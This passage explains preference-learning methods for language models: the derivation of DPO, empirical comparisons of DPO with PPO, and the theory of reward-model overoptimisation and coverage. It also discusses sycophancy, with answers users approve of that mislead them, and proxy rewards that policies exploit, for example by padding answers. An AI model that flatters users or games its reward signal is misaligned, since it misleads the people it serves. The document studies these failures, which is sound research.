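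Developers combine these methods. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two open models in Yang's study, were trained first by imitation, then with DPO, and then by reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards. OpenAI's 2025 account describes a similar mixture in less detail. Its models first imitate answers written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning then uses signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules and liked by users. When deciding whether to release a model, OpenAI also considers which of two answers users prefer in its trials.

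OpenAI's account shows that human approval still influenced ChatGPT in 2025, but not how large a part of the training it was. OpenAI doesn't say which training signals come from people, models or programs, or how much weight each gets.

### Labellers' approval and users' interests

Researchers can measure labellers' preferences fairly reliably. A second group of labellers, who had provided no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on data from four fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted those remaining labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from.

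Labellers can only guess what the person who wrote a prompt needed, and they don't see what happens afterwards. Users know more about what they need but may still approve of answers that harm them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites studies in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic answers even when those answers affected their judgments or decisions, and another in which sycophantic help misled people solving problems. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but users can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

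## Is reinforcement learning needed to learn from preferences?

InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant both learned through PPO, which takes a lot of computation and is hard to get right. Training can involve four large networks (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network), and the policy has to keep generating text for the reward model to score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that under certain assumptions most of this is unnecessary. Its method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss much like the one for fitting a reward model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, and the policy generates no text during training.

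### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same goal as PPO, which is to maximise the penalised reward for each prompt $x$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Written out in full, the formula for the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

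To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Putting this expression into the objective makes the reference policy cancel, and leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

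Researchers knew this formula before 2023 but could not easily use it, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{225}$ texts of 48 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that a comparison makes the sum unnecessary. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both texts answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

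$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the text the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. In the earlier example, the two summaries have rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, and the reference policy is equally likely to write either. At $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is 5.05 and the best policy writes them with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z$, or 1.62, but the difference between them is still 1.0.

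The last step replaces the unknown best policy with the policy in training and uses the ordinary loss for a reward model:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

The policy therefore doubles as a reward model. Its implicit reward for a text is $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

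### One comparison, worked through

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training has raised the log-probability of the preferred text by 2 nats relative to the reference policy and lowered that of the rejected text by 3 nats. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the preferred text has become about 7 times as likely and the rejected text about a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, the loss is 0.47.

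The gradient shows how the next training step will change the policy:

$$\nabla\,\text{loss} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the preferred text up and that of the rejected text down. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ weights each pair, and here it is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.38. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If the policy ranked the two texts wrongly by the same margin as here, the weight would be 0.62. If it ranked them correctly by a margin of 5, the weight would be less than 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the language model could degenerate.

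### When the two methods agree exactly

The derivation assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. It also requires the reference policy to give every text a probability above zero, because otherwise some log-ratios are undefined. The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the best of all possible policies, so the network must be able to represent that policy, and training must find it.

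Rafailov and colleagues proved that the reward can be written as the log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ without excluding anything important. If rewards differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, comparisons cannot distinguish them, and they lead to the same best policy. Each group of such rewards contains exactly one that has the log-ratio form.

The method also works best when the compared texts come from the reference policy. The texts in existing datasets often come from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a model to imitate the preferred texts and using it as the reference.

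### Film reviews, summaries and dialogue

In the first of three experiments, GPT-2 with 774 million parameters was trained to continue the openings of film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled six pairs of continuations for each of 25,000 openings. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, outperforming even PPO trained directly on the classifier's score.

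PPO lost to DPO in that last experiment even with the true reward, so the PPO runs must have failed to find the best policy for that reward. Both methods have the same objective, and no policy can earn more true reward at a given divergence than the best one. The experiment is good evidence that DPO is easier to optimise, but it doesn't show what a well-tuned PPO can do.

The second experiment used the Reddit posts and human comparisons from 2020, with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the summaries. At a temperature of 0, where the policy always picks its most likely next token, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references in about 61% of comparisons and PPO's in 57%. At higher temperatures, where the choice is more random, PPO's summaries could become as poor as those of untuned GPT-J, while DPO's win rate changed much less. On news articles, which neither policy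 had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%.

Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to check GPT-4's judgments. The table shows the share of comparisons each method won against PPO at a temperature of 0. GPT-4 judged the comparisons with two prompts, one that asked only which summary was better and one that also asked which was more concise.

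| Method | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Imitation only, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

With the concise prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of the DPO comparisons, while two people agreed with each other on 65%. GPT-4 also ranked the three methods in the same order as people did, but rated all three lower. Whether DPO beat PPO depended on which of the two prompts GPT-4 was given. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because, with the simple one, GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. DPO's four-point lead over PPO in the main result is smaller than the difference a change of prompt can make.

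In the third experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model answered single questions from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 preferred to the ones that people had chosen in the dataset. It did about as well as best-of-128 sampling. The researchers did not properly test DPO against PPO. They could not get better replies from a publicly available PPO model than from untuned Pythia, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute.

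### A better-tuned PPO

DPO spread quickly among developers of open models because it was simple and needed little compute. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO had looked weak because few people had tuned it well. They changed PPO by rescaling its estimates of how much better than expected each action was, training on much larger batches, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the policy being trained.

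These changes greatly improved PPO's results on APPS, a set of programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model trained by imitation solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. Ordinary PPO lowered this to 18.0%, and PPO with all three changes raised it to 44.4%. Anyone who tested only ordinary PPO would have concluded that PPO makes the model worse.

Xu's group also tested iterative DPO. In each round, the current policy generates new answers, a reward model or a set of test cases labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the labeled answers.

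| Task | Imitation | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, 7B model | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory, 34B model | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, 34B model | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

CodeContests consists of harder programming problems, and the figures are the share solved with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets and solved no problems. It was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, rather than on programs it had written itself. On the safety task, DPO reached 95.8% only after changes to its training. Starting from a model that had imitated unrelated instructions, it reached 55.4%. Imitating safe answers from the same dataset raised this to 71.8%, and the rest of the gain came from removing pairs in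 which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. A separate evaluation model scored PPO's answers as more helpful than those of either version of DPO.

The gap was smaller on ordinary dialogue. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies in 42% of comparisons with DPO, preferred DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. PPO won 36% of comparisons with iterative DPO and lost 28%.

The rewards in the programming experiments came from test cases rather than people, so the results show how well each method optimises an almost perfect signal. They may not carry over to human comparisons, which contain mistakes that could affect the methods differently. PPO did not always help. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0% of introductory APPS problems after imitation and 29.4% after PPO.

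### Is the choice of algorithm more important than the data?

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods by training models on the same preference data from five datasets. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Before preference training, it averaged 56.8 across 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and following instructions.

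| Training data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a website) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 (users' choices) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (judged by a language model) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (judged by a language model) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. It did better at programming, safety and reasoning but was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The data made more difference than the algorithm. Moving from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised DPO's average by 6.3 points, about nine times the average gain from switching to PPO.

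PPO can also use prompts for which nobody has compared any answers, since the policy writes the answers and the reward model scores them. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy on those problems rose from 46% before preference training to 62%. However, adding mathematics and programming prompts did not improve general performance. A larger reward model also made little difference to PPO. Using the 70-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 16 answers raised scores by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the 13-billion-parameter model, but PPO training with the two models gave average scores of 62.8 and 62.2, and most of that difference came from mathematics.

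The text of a repeat with the newer Llama 3 model says that DPO did better than PPO, but the results table has DPO at 64.1 and PPO at 64.9 and 65.8 in two runs. A third PPO run, with the mixed prompts, reached only 58.9. PPO's advantage in these tests is therefore small and depends on the setup. DPO takes much less compute to run.

### Online text with the same loss

DPO and PPO differ in so many ways that these comparisons cannot isolate the cause of the gap. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss, a close relative of DPO called IPO, for online and offline training and changed only where the texts came from. In offline training, the policy learned from a fixed set of pairs. In online training, it generated the pairs, and a preference model trained on the fixed set chose the better text in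 each.

The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter preference model instead of people as the ground truth, both to relabel four datasets and to judge the results. The policies had 770 million parameters. On all four datasets, the best online policy beat the best offline one, and online training generally gave better results at the same KL divergence. The researchers had tried several settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

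Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it sees more varied text. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When the same pairs, with the same labels, were put in random order, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original fixed data, except on Chatbot Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the texts need to come from a policy similar to the current one, but not necessarily identical to it.

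Better texts did not make up for the lack of online training. Tang and colleagues collected pairs in which a fully trained online policy had written both answers, and trained a new policy offline on them. The new policy improved only slightly on its starting point and remained far worse than the one that had written the data. This contradicts the theory, which predicts that offline training should improve on the policy that wrote the data. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes that the policy that wrote the data gives every possible text some probability, so that any text could appear in the data. They had more success with data written by the policy from which training starts.

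Offline policies also ranked the pairs in the dataset more accurately, picking the preferred text 60% to 70% of the time. Online policies were right slightly less than half the time but still wrote better answers. Lowering a policy's DPO or IPO loss therefore does not necessarily improve what it writes.

### Where the probability goes

The reason is that the loss depends only on the ratio of the two texts' probabilities. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either text. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that writes the preferred text with probability 0.9 and the rejected one with probability 0.009 has a loss of 0.49. A policy with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 has the same loss, although almost 90% of its answers are texts that nobody has compared.

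Xu and colleagues built a counterexample from this. The reference policy produces each of two answers half the time and never produces a third, and people have compared only the first two. DPO can reach its lowest possible loss with a policy that produces the third answer 90% of the time. PPO cannot reach this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference policy never produces.

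In the example, the reference policy gives the third answer zero probability, whereas real language models give every text some probability. But PPO and DPO still differ when the third answer is merely rare. If the reference policy produces it one time in a million, the KL penalty for producing it 90% of the time is about 1.4 at $\beta = 0.1$. PPO applies that penalty whenever the policy produces the answer in training, but the DPO loss never includes it. PPO would still go wrong if the reward model overrated the third answer by more than the penalty. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that both the reward model and DPO overrated some answers missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's penalty kept such answers rare.

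The same property lets DPO make preferred texts less likely. In the worked comparison, the log-probability of the preferred text rose by 2 nats and that of the rejected text fell by 3. If they had fallen by 1 nat and 6 nats instead, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss still 0.47, but the policy would produce the preferred text only about a third as often as the reference policy. The gradient pushes the preferred text's probability up, but the same network determines both probabilities. If two summaries of the beach post differ only in whether the couple are cycling or driving, a change that makes the rejected summary less likely can easily make the preferred one less likely too.

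Tang's group found that the preferred texts became less likely in every experiment, online and offline, and that the fall was especially clear offline. They cite other researchers who saw a milder fall on different data. A fall is not always harmful, since the preferred text in a pair may be mediocre and the policy may have moved to something better. Only online training provides a check on this, because the preference model scores what the policy currently writes.

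DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In Tang's experiments with IPO, both online and offline, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The implicit reward is still estimated from a limited number of comparisons, and the policy can fit errors in that estimate as well as the real preferences. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed a slight fall in performance late in DPO training on dialogue and asked whether overoptimisation was the cause.

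### Why would a detour through a reward model help?

These results are puzzling because, in online training, the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and the new texts contain no new human judgments. Passing data through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that under ideal conditions both methods produce the same policy, regardless of the number of comparisons or the texts they cover. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards.

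They then tried to meet these conditions in practice to see whether the gap would disappear. Using Pythia models and the Reddit summaries, they trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on the same comparisons. For the online version, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The online policies still won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new labels.

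Swamy's group tested several explanations for the advantage of online training. Adding enough posts to almost triple the training set hardly raised the win rate, so the advantage probably does not come from more data. It also does not seem to depend on the reward model learning from the varied sources in the 2020 comparisons, because online training still improved the DPO policy when the researchers replaced these with pairs from a single model. Poor control of the KL divergence may contribute, as theorists of coverage have argued, but the online and offline runs here used the same penalty and the gap remained.

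The reward model, however, predicted unseen comparisons more accurately than a network of the same size whose reward had to be a sum of token log-probabilities. DPO's implicit reward, which comes from its policy, was less accurate still. When each model picked the best of $N$ summaries, the results ranked in the same order.

The researchers' explanation is that recognising a good text is simpler than writing one. They illustrate a similar idea with a maze, where you can judge a path by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but need to know the right direction in every square to walk it yourself. A DPO policy has to learn to write good text directly from comparisons, since its probability for each token must reflect how good the rest of the text is likely to be. A separate reward model only has to learn to recognise good text. Reinforcement learning then computes a policy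 from the reward model, and considers only policies that are best for some simple reward.

To explain why a simple reward is easier to learn when the reward model and the policy are equally large, Swamy and colleagues assume that neural networks, even those large enough to learn complicated functions, need fewer examples to learn simple ones. As evidence that rewards for summaries are simple, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

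If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. In one test, the policy wrote summaries of only two words, which required little planning, and online training raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In a second test, the researchers replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that takes word order into account. A reward model could predict this score exactly only if it had learned the reference text, and a policy that had learned the text could copy it. Online training brought no improvement here. Another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

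Both results fit the prediction, but each test changed more than the difficulty of judging. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the two-word summaries, and summaries that short may leave little room for any method to improve them. All the experiments used one family of models and one kind of task. If the explanation is right, the gap should also close with enough comparisons, because the data would then determine the policy directly. On the Reddit data, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the number of comparisons. They take this to mean that the dataset is still far too small, which is possible but hard to test.

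Tang's shuffled data suggest that a simple reward does not fully explain the benefit. A preference model had labelled those pairs, so they already included whatever a separate judge contributes, yet they were of little use once shuffled. In Swamy's experiments, the policy trained on texts it had just written. The benefit may require both a good judge and texts close to what the policy currently writes.

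### Methods between DPO and PPO

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss and needs no value network, but like PPO it trains on new texts from the policy, which a reward model labels. The safety and dialogue results suggest that this recovers much of PPO's advantage on ordinary answers, although Xu's iterative version fell well short of PPO on programming.

A reward model gives scores as well as winners, and DPO throws the scores away. Regression methods use them. In REBEL, which Swamy and colleagues cite as an alternative to DPO's loss, the name refers to regressing relative rewards. For two texts $y$ and $y'$ and the policy $\pi_t$ at the start of a round, the loss is the squared error

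$$\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2.$$

The regression uses the same identity as DPO. If the reward model scores one text 0.5 higher than the other, the loss reaches zero when the margin in the brackets is 0.5 and rises again beyond it. At that margin DPO, which is told only which text won, would still push the margin up with a weight of 0.38. The regression is only as good as the scores. It also can't be used on a fixed set of comparisons without first training a reward model, which is why Swamy's group did not use it in their tests.

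The developers of some open models, such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, combine offline preference training with reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used online reinforcement learning. Companies rarely publish comparisons of the alternatives at that scale. In the comparisons of DPO and PPO described here, no policy had more than 34 billion parameters.

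The theory is also still changing. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) cites a 2026 conference paper whose title describes DPO as a "misspecified estimator". An estimator is misspecified when the set of models being fitted does not contain the true answer, which here would mean that the network cannot represent the policy in the derivation.

Swamy's explanation also implies that online training should have a larger advantage for tasks that take many steps, such as long conversations or operating software, than for summaries. Planning is harder in these tasks, while judging the outcome may stay simple. Swamy and colleagues left this prediction for others to test.

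## Why can a well-fitted reward model still produce a bad policy?

The reward models of 2020 predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did, but optimising a policy too strongly against one of them made its summaries progressively worse. This suggests that fitting people's comparisons well is not enough to ensure a good policy. Researchers have since measured how quality declines as optimisation continues, and theorists have worked out when not to trust a reward model in training a policy.

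### Measuring the decline

Drawing such a curve takes a large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-$N$ sampling in some experiments and PPO in others, and tracked the policy's gold score.

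Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and let the starting policy's average gold score be 0. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

We write the coefficients in the best-of-$N$ formula as $a$ and $b$. Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ already stands for the strength of the KL penalty here. The coefficient $a$ is the initial gain in true reward per unit of distance, and $b$ sets how fast that gain shrinks. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The score falls back to 0 at $d = 4$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 24 million answers.

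The logarithm makes the decline more gradual for PPO. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at about 1.5 when the divergence is 55 and returns to 0 at a divergence of about 400. In the experiments, PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-$N$, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. The two methods looked much more alike at the same proxy score, as in the 2020 summarisation experiments.

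Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula after seeing results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. The PPO formula is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits DPO and related methods. When GPT-4's win rates replaced the gold score, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

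Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, along a smooth curve, while $a$ stayed about the same for PPO. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict how high the gold score would rise for a proxy of a given size. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. More comparisons helped after that, but they found no clean formula for the effect of adding data. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help.

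Two results were unexpected. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as that of a policy with 1.2 billion, although one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner. Adding a KL penalty to PPO also did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop moving earlier, much as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

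The design leaves out some of the errors that matter most when people do the labelling. The gold model is right by definition, so the experiment cannot show what happens when labellers prefer a fluent but false answer. The gold model's labels also contained no random mistakes. All the models shared the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues note that correlations between reward models might mean the results don't carry over to human labels. They ran the main experiments on only one kind of data, though they saw similar-looking curves on another.

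### Why noise alone cannot explain the fall

Random errors in the proxy's scores can't produce the whole curve, although a policy that seeks high scores does select answers whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose each proxy score is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average is then, on average, 1 above average in true reward, and an answer that scores 4 above average is 2 above. True reward rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it keeps rising with more optimisation.

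True reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that length is always good, and a policy can then write answers much longer than any in that data. They attribute $b$ mostly to failures of this kind and part of the shortfall in $a$ to ordinary noise. This is their interpretation of the curves, since the experiments did not separate the two kinds of error.

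### What a fitted reward model knows

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, made the argument precise for simple rewards. They assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $m$ known features. For a language model, learning such a reward is like training only the last layer of the network. They fit the weights by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising the usual reward-model loss.

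With $n$ comparisons, the error in the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)} \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{m+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights and $c$ does not depend on $n$. The matrix $\Sigma$ makes all the difference. It records how the two options in each comparison differed, so an error counts only to the extent that the data could have revealed it. If every pair of summaries had the same length, the weight on length could take any permitted value without affecting the left-hand side. The reward model would still predict new comparisons of equally long summaries very well. A policy trained on it could then fill its summaries with padding.

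The same thing happens with options that people have compared only a few times. Suppose people have tested option A thoroughly, and have compared option C with A three times, choosing C twice. The maximum-likelihood estimate of C's advantage is $\log(2/1)$, or 0.69, so a policy that trusts the reward model picks C. But the standard error of that estimate is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac13}} \approx 1.22.$$

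C could easily be worse than A. If C's true reward were 1.0 lower than A's, it would still win at least two of three comparisons about 18% of the time. With 20 such options, at least one would look better than A about 98% of the time, and a policy that searches for the highest score would find it.

A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help, because the extra comparisons may all concern other options. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four options in which the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood estimate of reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons $n$ greater than 1.

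### Subtracting the uncertainty

One remedy, which theorists call pessimism, is to judge each option by a low but plausible estimate of its reward. Subtracting one standard error from C's estimated advantage gives $0.69 - 1.22 = -0.53$, so the cautious choice is A. If C had won 200 of 300 comparisons instead, the estimate would still be 0.69, but the standard error would be only 0.12. The low estimate would then be 0.57, and the cautious choice would be C.

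In Zhu's general version, the program considers every set of weights close enough to the estimate and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. It measures rewards relative to a reference point, which was A here, because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. In the example with four options, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of comparisons, $n$, halves it.

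The guarantee holds only if the comparisons cover the best policy, meaning that they contain enough information about the features of the answers it would give. They need not cover bad policies. Without pessimism, the usual guarantees require the data to cover every policy the algorithm might choose. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls these two requirements single-policy and all-policy coverage. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor on problems of this kind.

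These results show how the error scales, but not how many comparisons to collect. The constant $c$ depends on the range of possible rewards, because the size of a large reward gap is hard to estimate from people's choices when they nearly always pick the better option. If the product of the bounds on the features and the weights is 5, one factor in the error bound is about 150. Offsetting that factor with more data would take more than 20,000 times as many comparisons.

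Zhu's theorem explains how a reward model can pass its tests and still lead to a bad policy, as happened in 2020, but it doesn't establish that the 2020 model failed for this reason. Zhu and colleagues' experiments used simulated data, and they acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They suggest practical substitutes, including the KL penalty in InstructGPT, which keeps the policy near the answers in the data. In Gao's experiments, the penalty did no better than early stopping, which gives some reason to doubt that substitute.

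### From single answers to trajectories

A robot's reward may depend on a whole sequence of actions, and nobody knows in advance which features matter. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extended pessimism to this case. The researcher still has to specify a class of possible reward functions that contains the true one, but the class can consist of neural networks.

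Their algorithm, FREEHAND, first finds the reward function that best fits the comparisons, then keeps every function in the class that fits almost as well. For A and C, suppose it keeps every reward difference whose log-likelihood is within 0.5 of the best, which gives a range from about −0.5 to 2.0. FREEHAND chooses the policy whose worst result under any of the kept functions is highest, so it would again choose A.

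Coverage is harder to achieve for whole trajectories than for single actions. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions at each of ten steps, and the recordings show it choosing at random. On average, each of the best policy's actions appears in half of the recordings, but the complete sequence appears in one of every 1,024. Zhan and colleagues proved that learning from comparisons requires a kind of coverage that ordinary reinforcement learning, with a visible reward at every step, does not. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this to mean that coverage of whole trajectories is essential, and gives an algorithm with a guarantee under that condition.

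*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) narrows the gap with a guarantee for comparisons that depends on how well the data cover individual states and actions. Its result probably differs from Zhan's because Zhan's setting allows any reward for a whole trajectory. If the robot's reward is the sum of ten separate rewards, random recordings can reveal them, since each action appears alongside many combinations of the others. But if the robot earns a reward only when all ten actions are right, almost every comparison is between two failures. The 2026 paper warns that rewards that are not simple sums may require an impractical amount of data to learn from outcomes.

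This theory fits the early experiment in which a Pong player trained on labels from random play never tried to score. Those labels did not cover good play. A pessimistic method might have avoided situations where the reward model was unreliable, but it could not have learned to win from those labels, because it competes only with policies that the data cover. Zhan's paper presents algorithms and proofs rather than tests on robots. The search for the best policy under the least favourable reward is too hard to compute in general, although the paper describes a simplified version for practical use.

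### Why DPO needs broader coverage

DPO and PPO can start from the same comparisons, yet PPO often produces the better policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that the two methods need different coverage from the comparison data. They count PPO as online because its policy generates new texts during training, even though no person judges those texts.

In Xu's counterexample, DPO moves probability to an answer that nobody has compared, but DPO's implicit reward could be badly wrong. Song's group built on this example and showed that a small error is enough. Suppose the reference policy writes only two summaries, and DPO's implicit reward is 0.05 too low for both. The difference between the rewards is exactly right, so the comparisons cannot reveal the error. At $\beta = 0.1$, each summary ends up with $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of the probability it should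 have. The other 39% can go to a third summary that the reference policy would never write.

Under PPO, that third summary would incur a KL penalty. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ from the reference policy, so the data need to cover only policies within that limit. Engineers can enforce the limit by clipping the reward model's scores, but DPO has no separate reward model whose scores they could clip.

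Song and colleagues proved that DPO reaches a good policy if the reference policy covers every possible text. This means that, for some number $G$, no policy is more than $G$ times as likely as the reference policy to write any given text. But no policy can give every text a substantial probability, so for texts of 48 tokens $G$ must be larger than $10^{225}$, the number of possible texts. A $G$ this large makes the guarantee useless for a language model.

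The guarantee for PPO may also be weak. A policy with a divergence of 10 from the reference policy can write some text half the time even if the reference policy is roughly $e^{20}$, or 500 million, times less likely to write it. Song and colleagues must therefore assume that such ratios stay reasonably small near the reference policy. Both guarantees also assume that the learned reward is accurate, on average, for texts from the reference policy.

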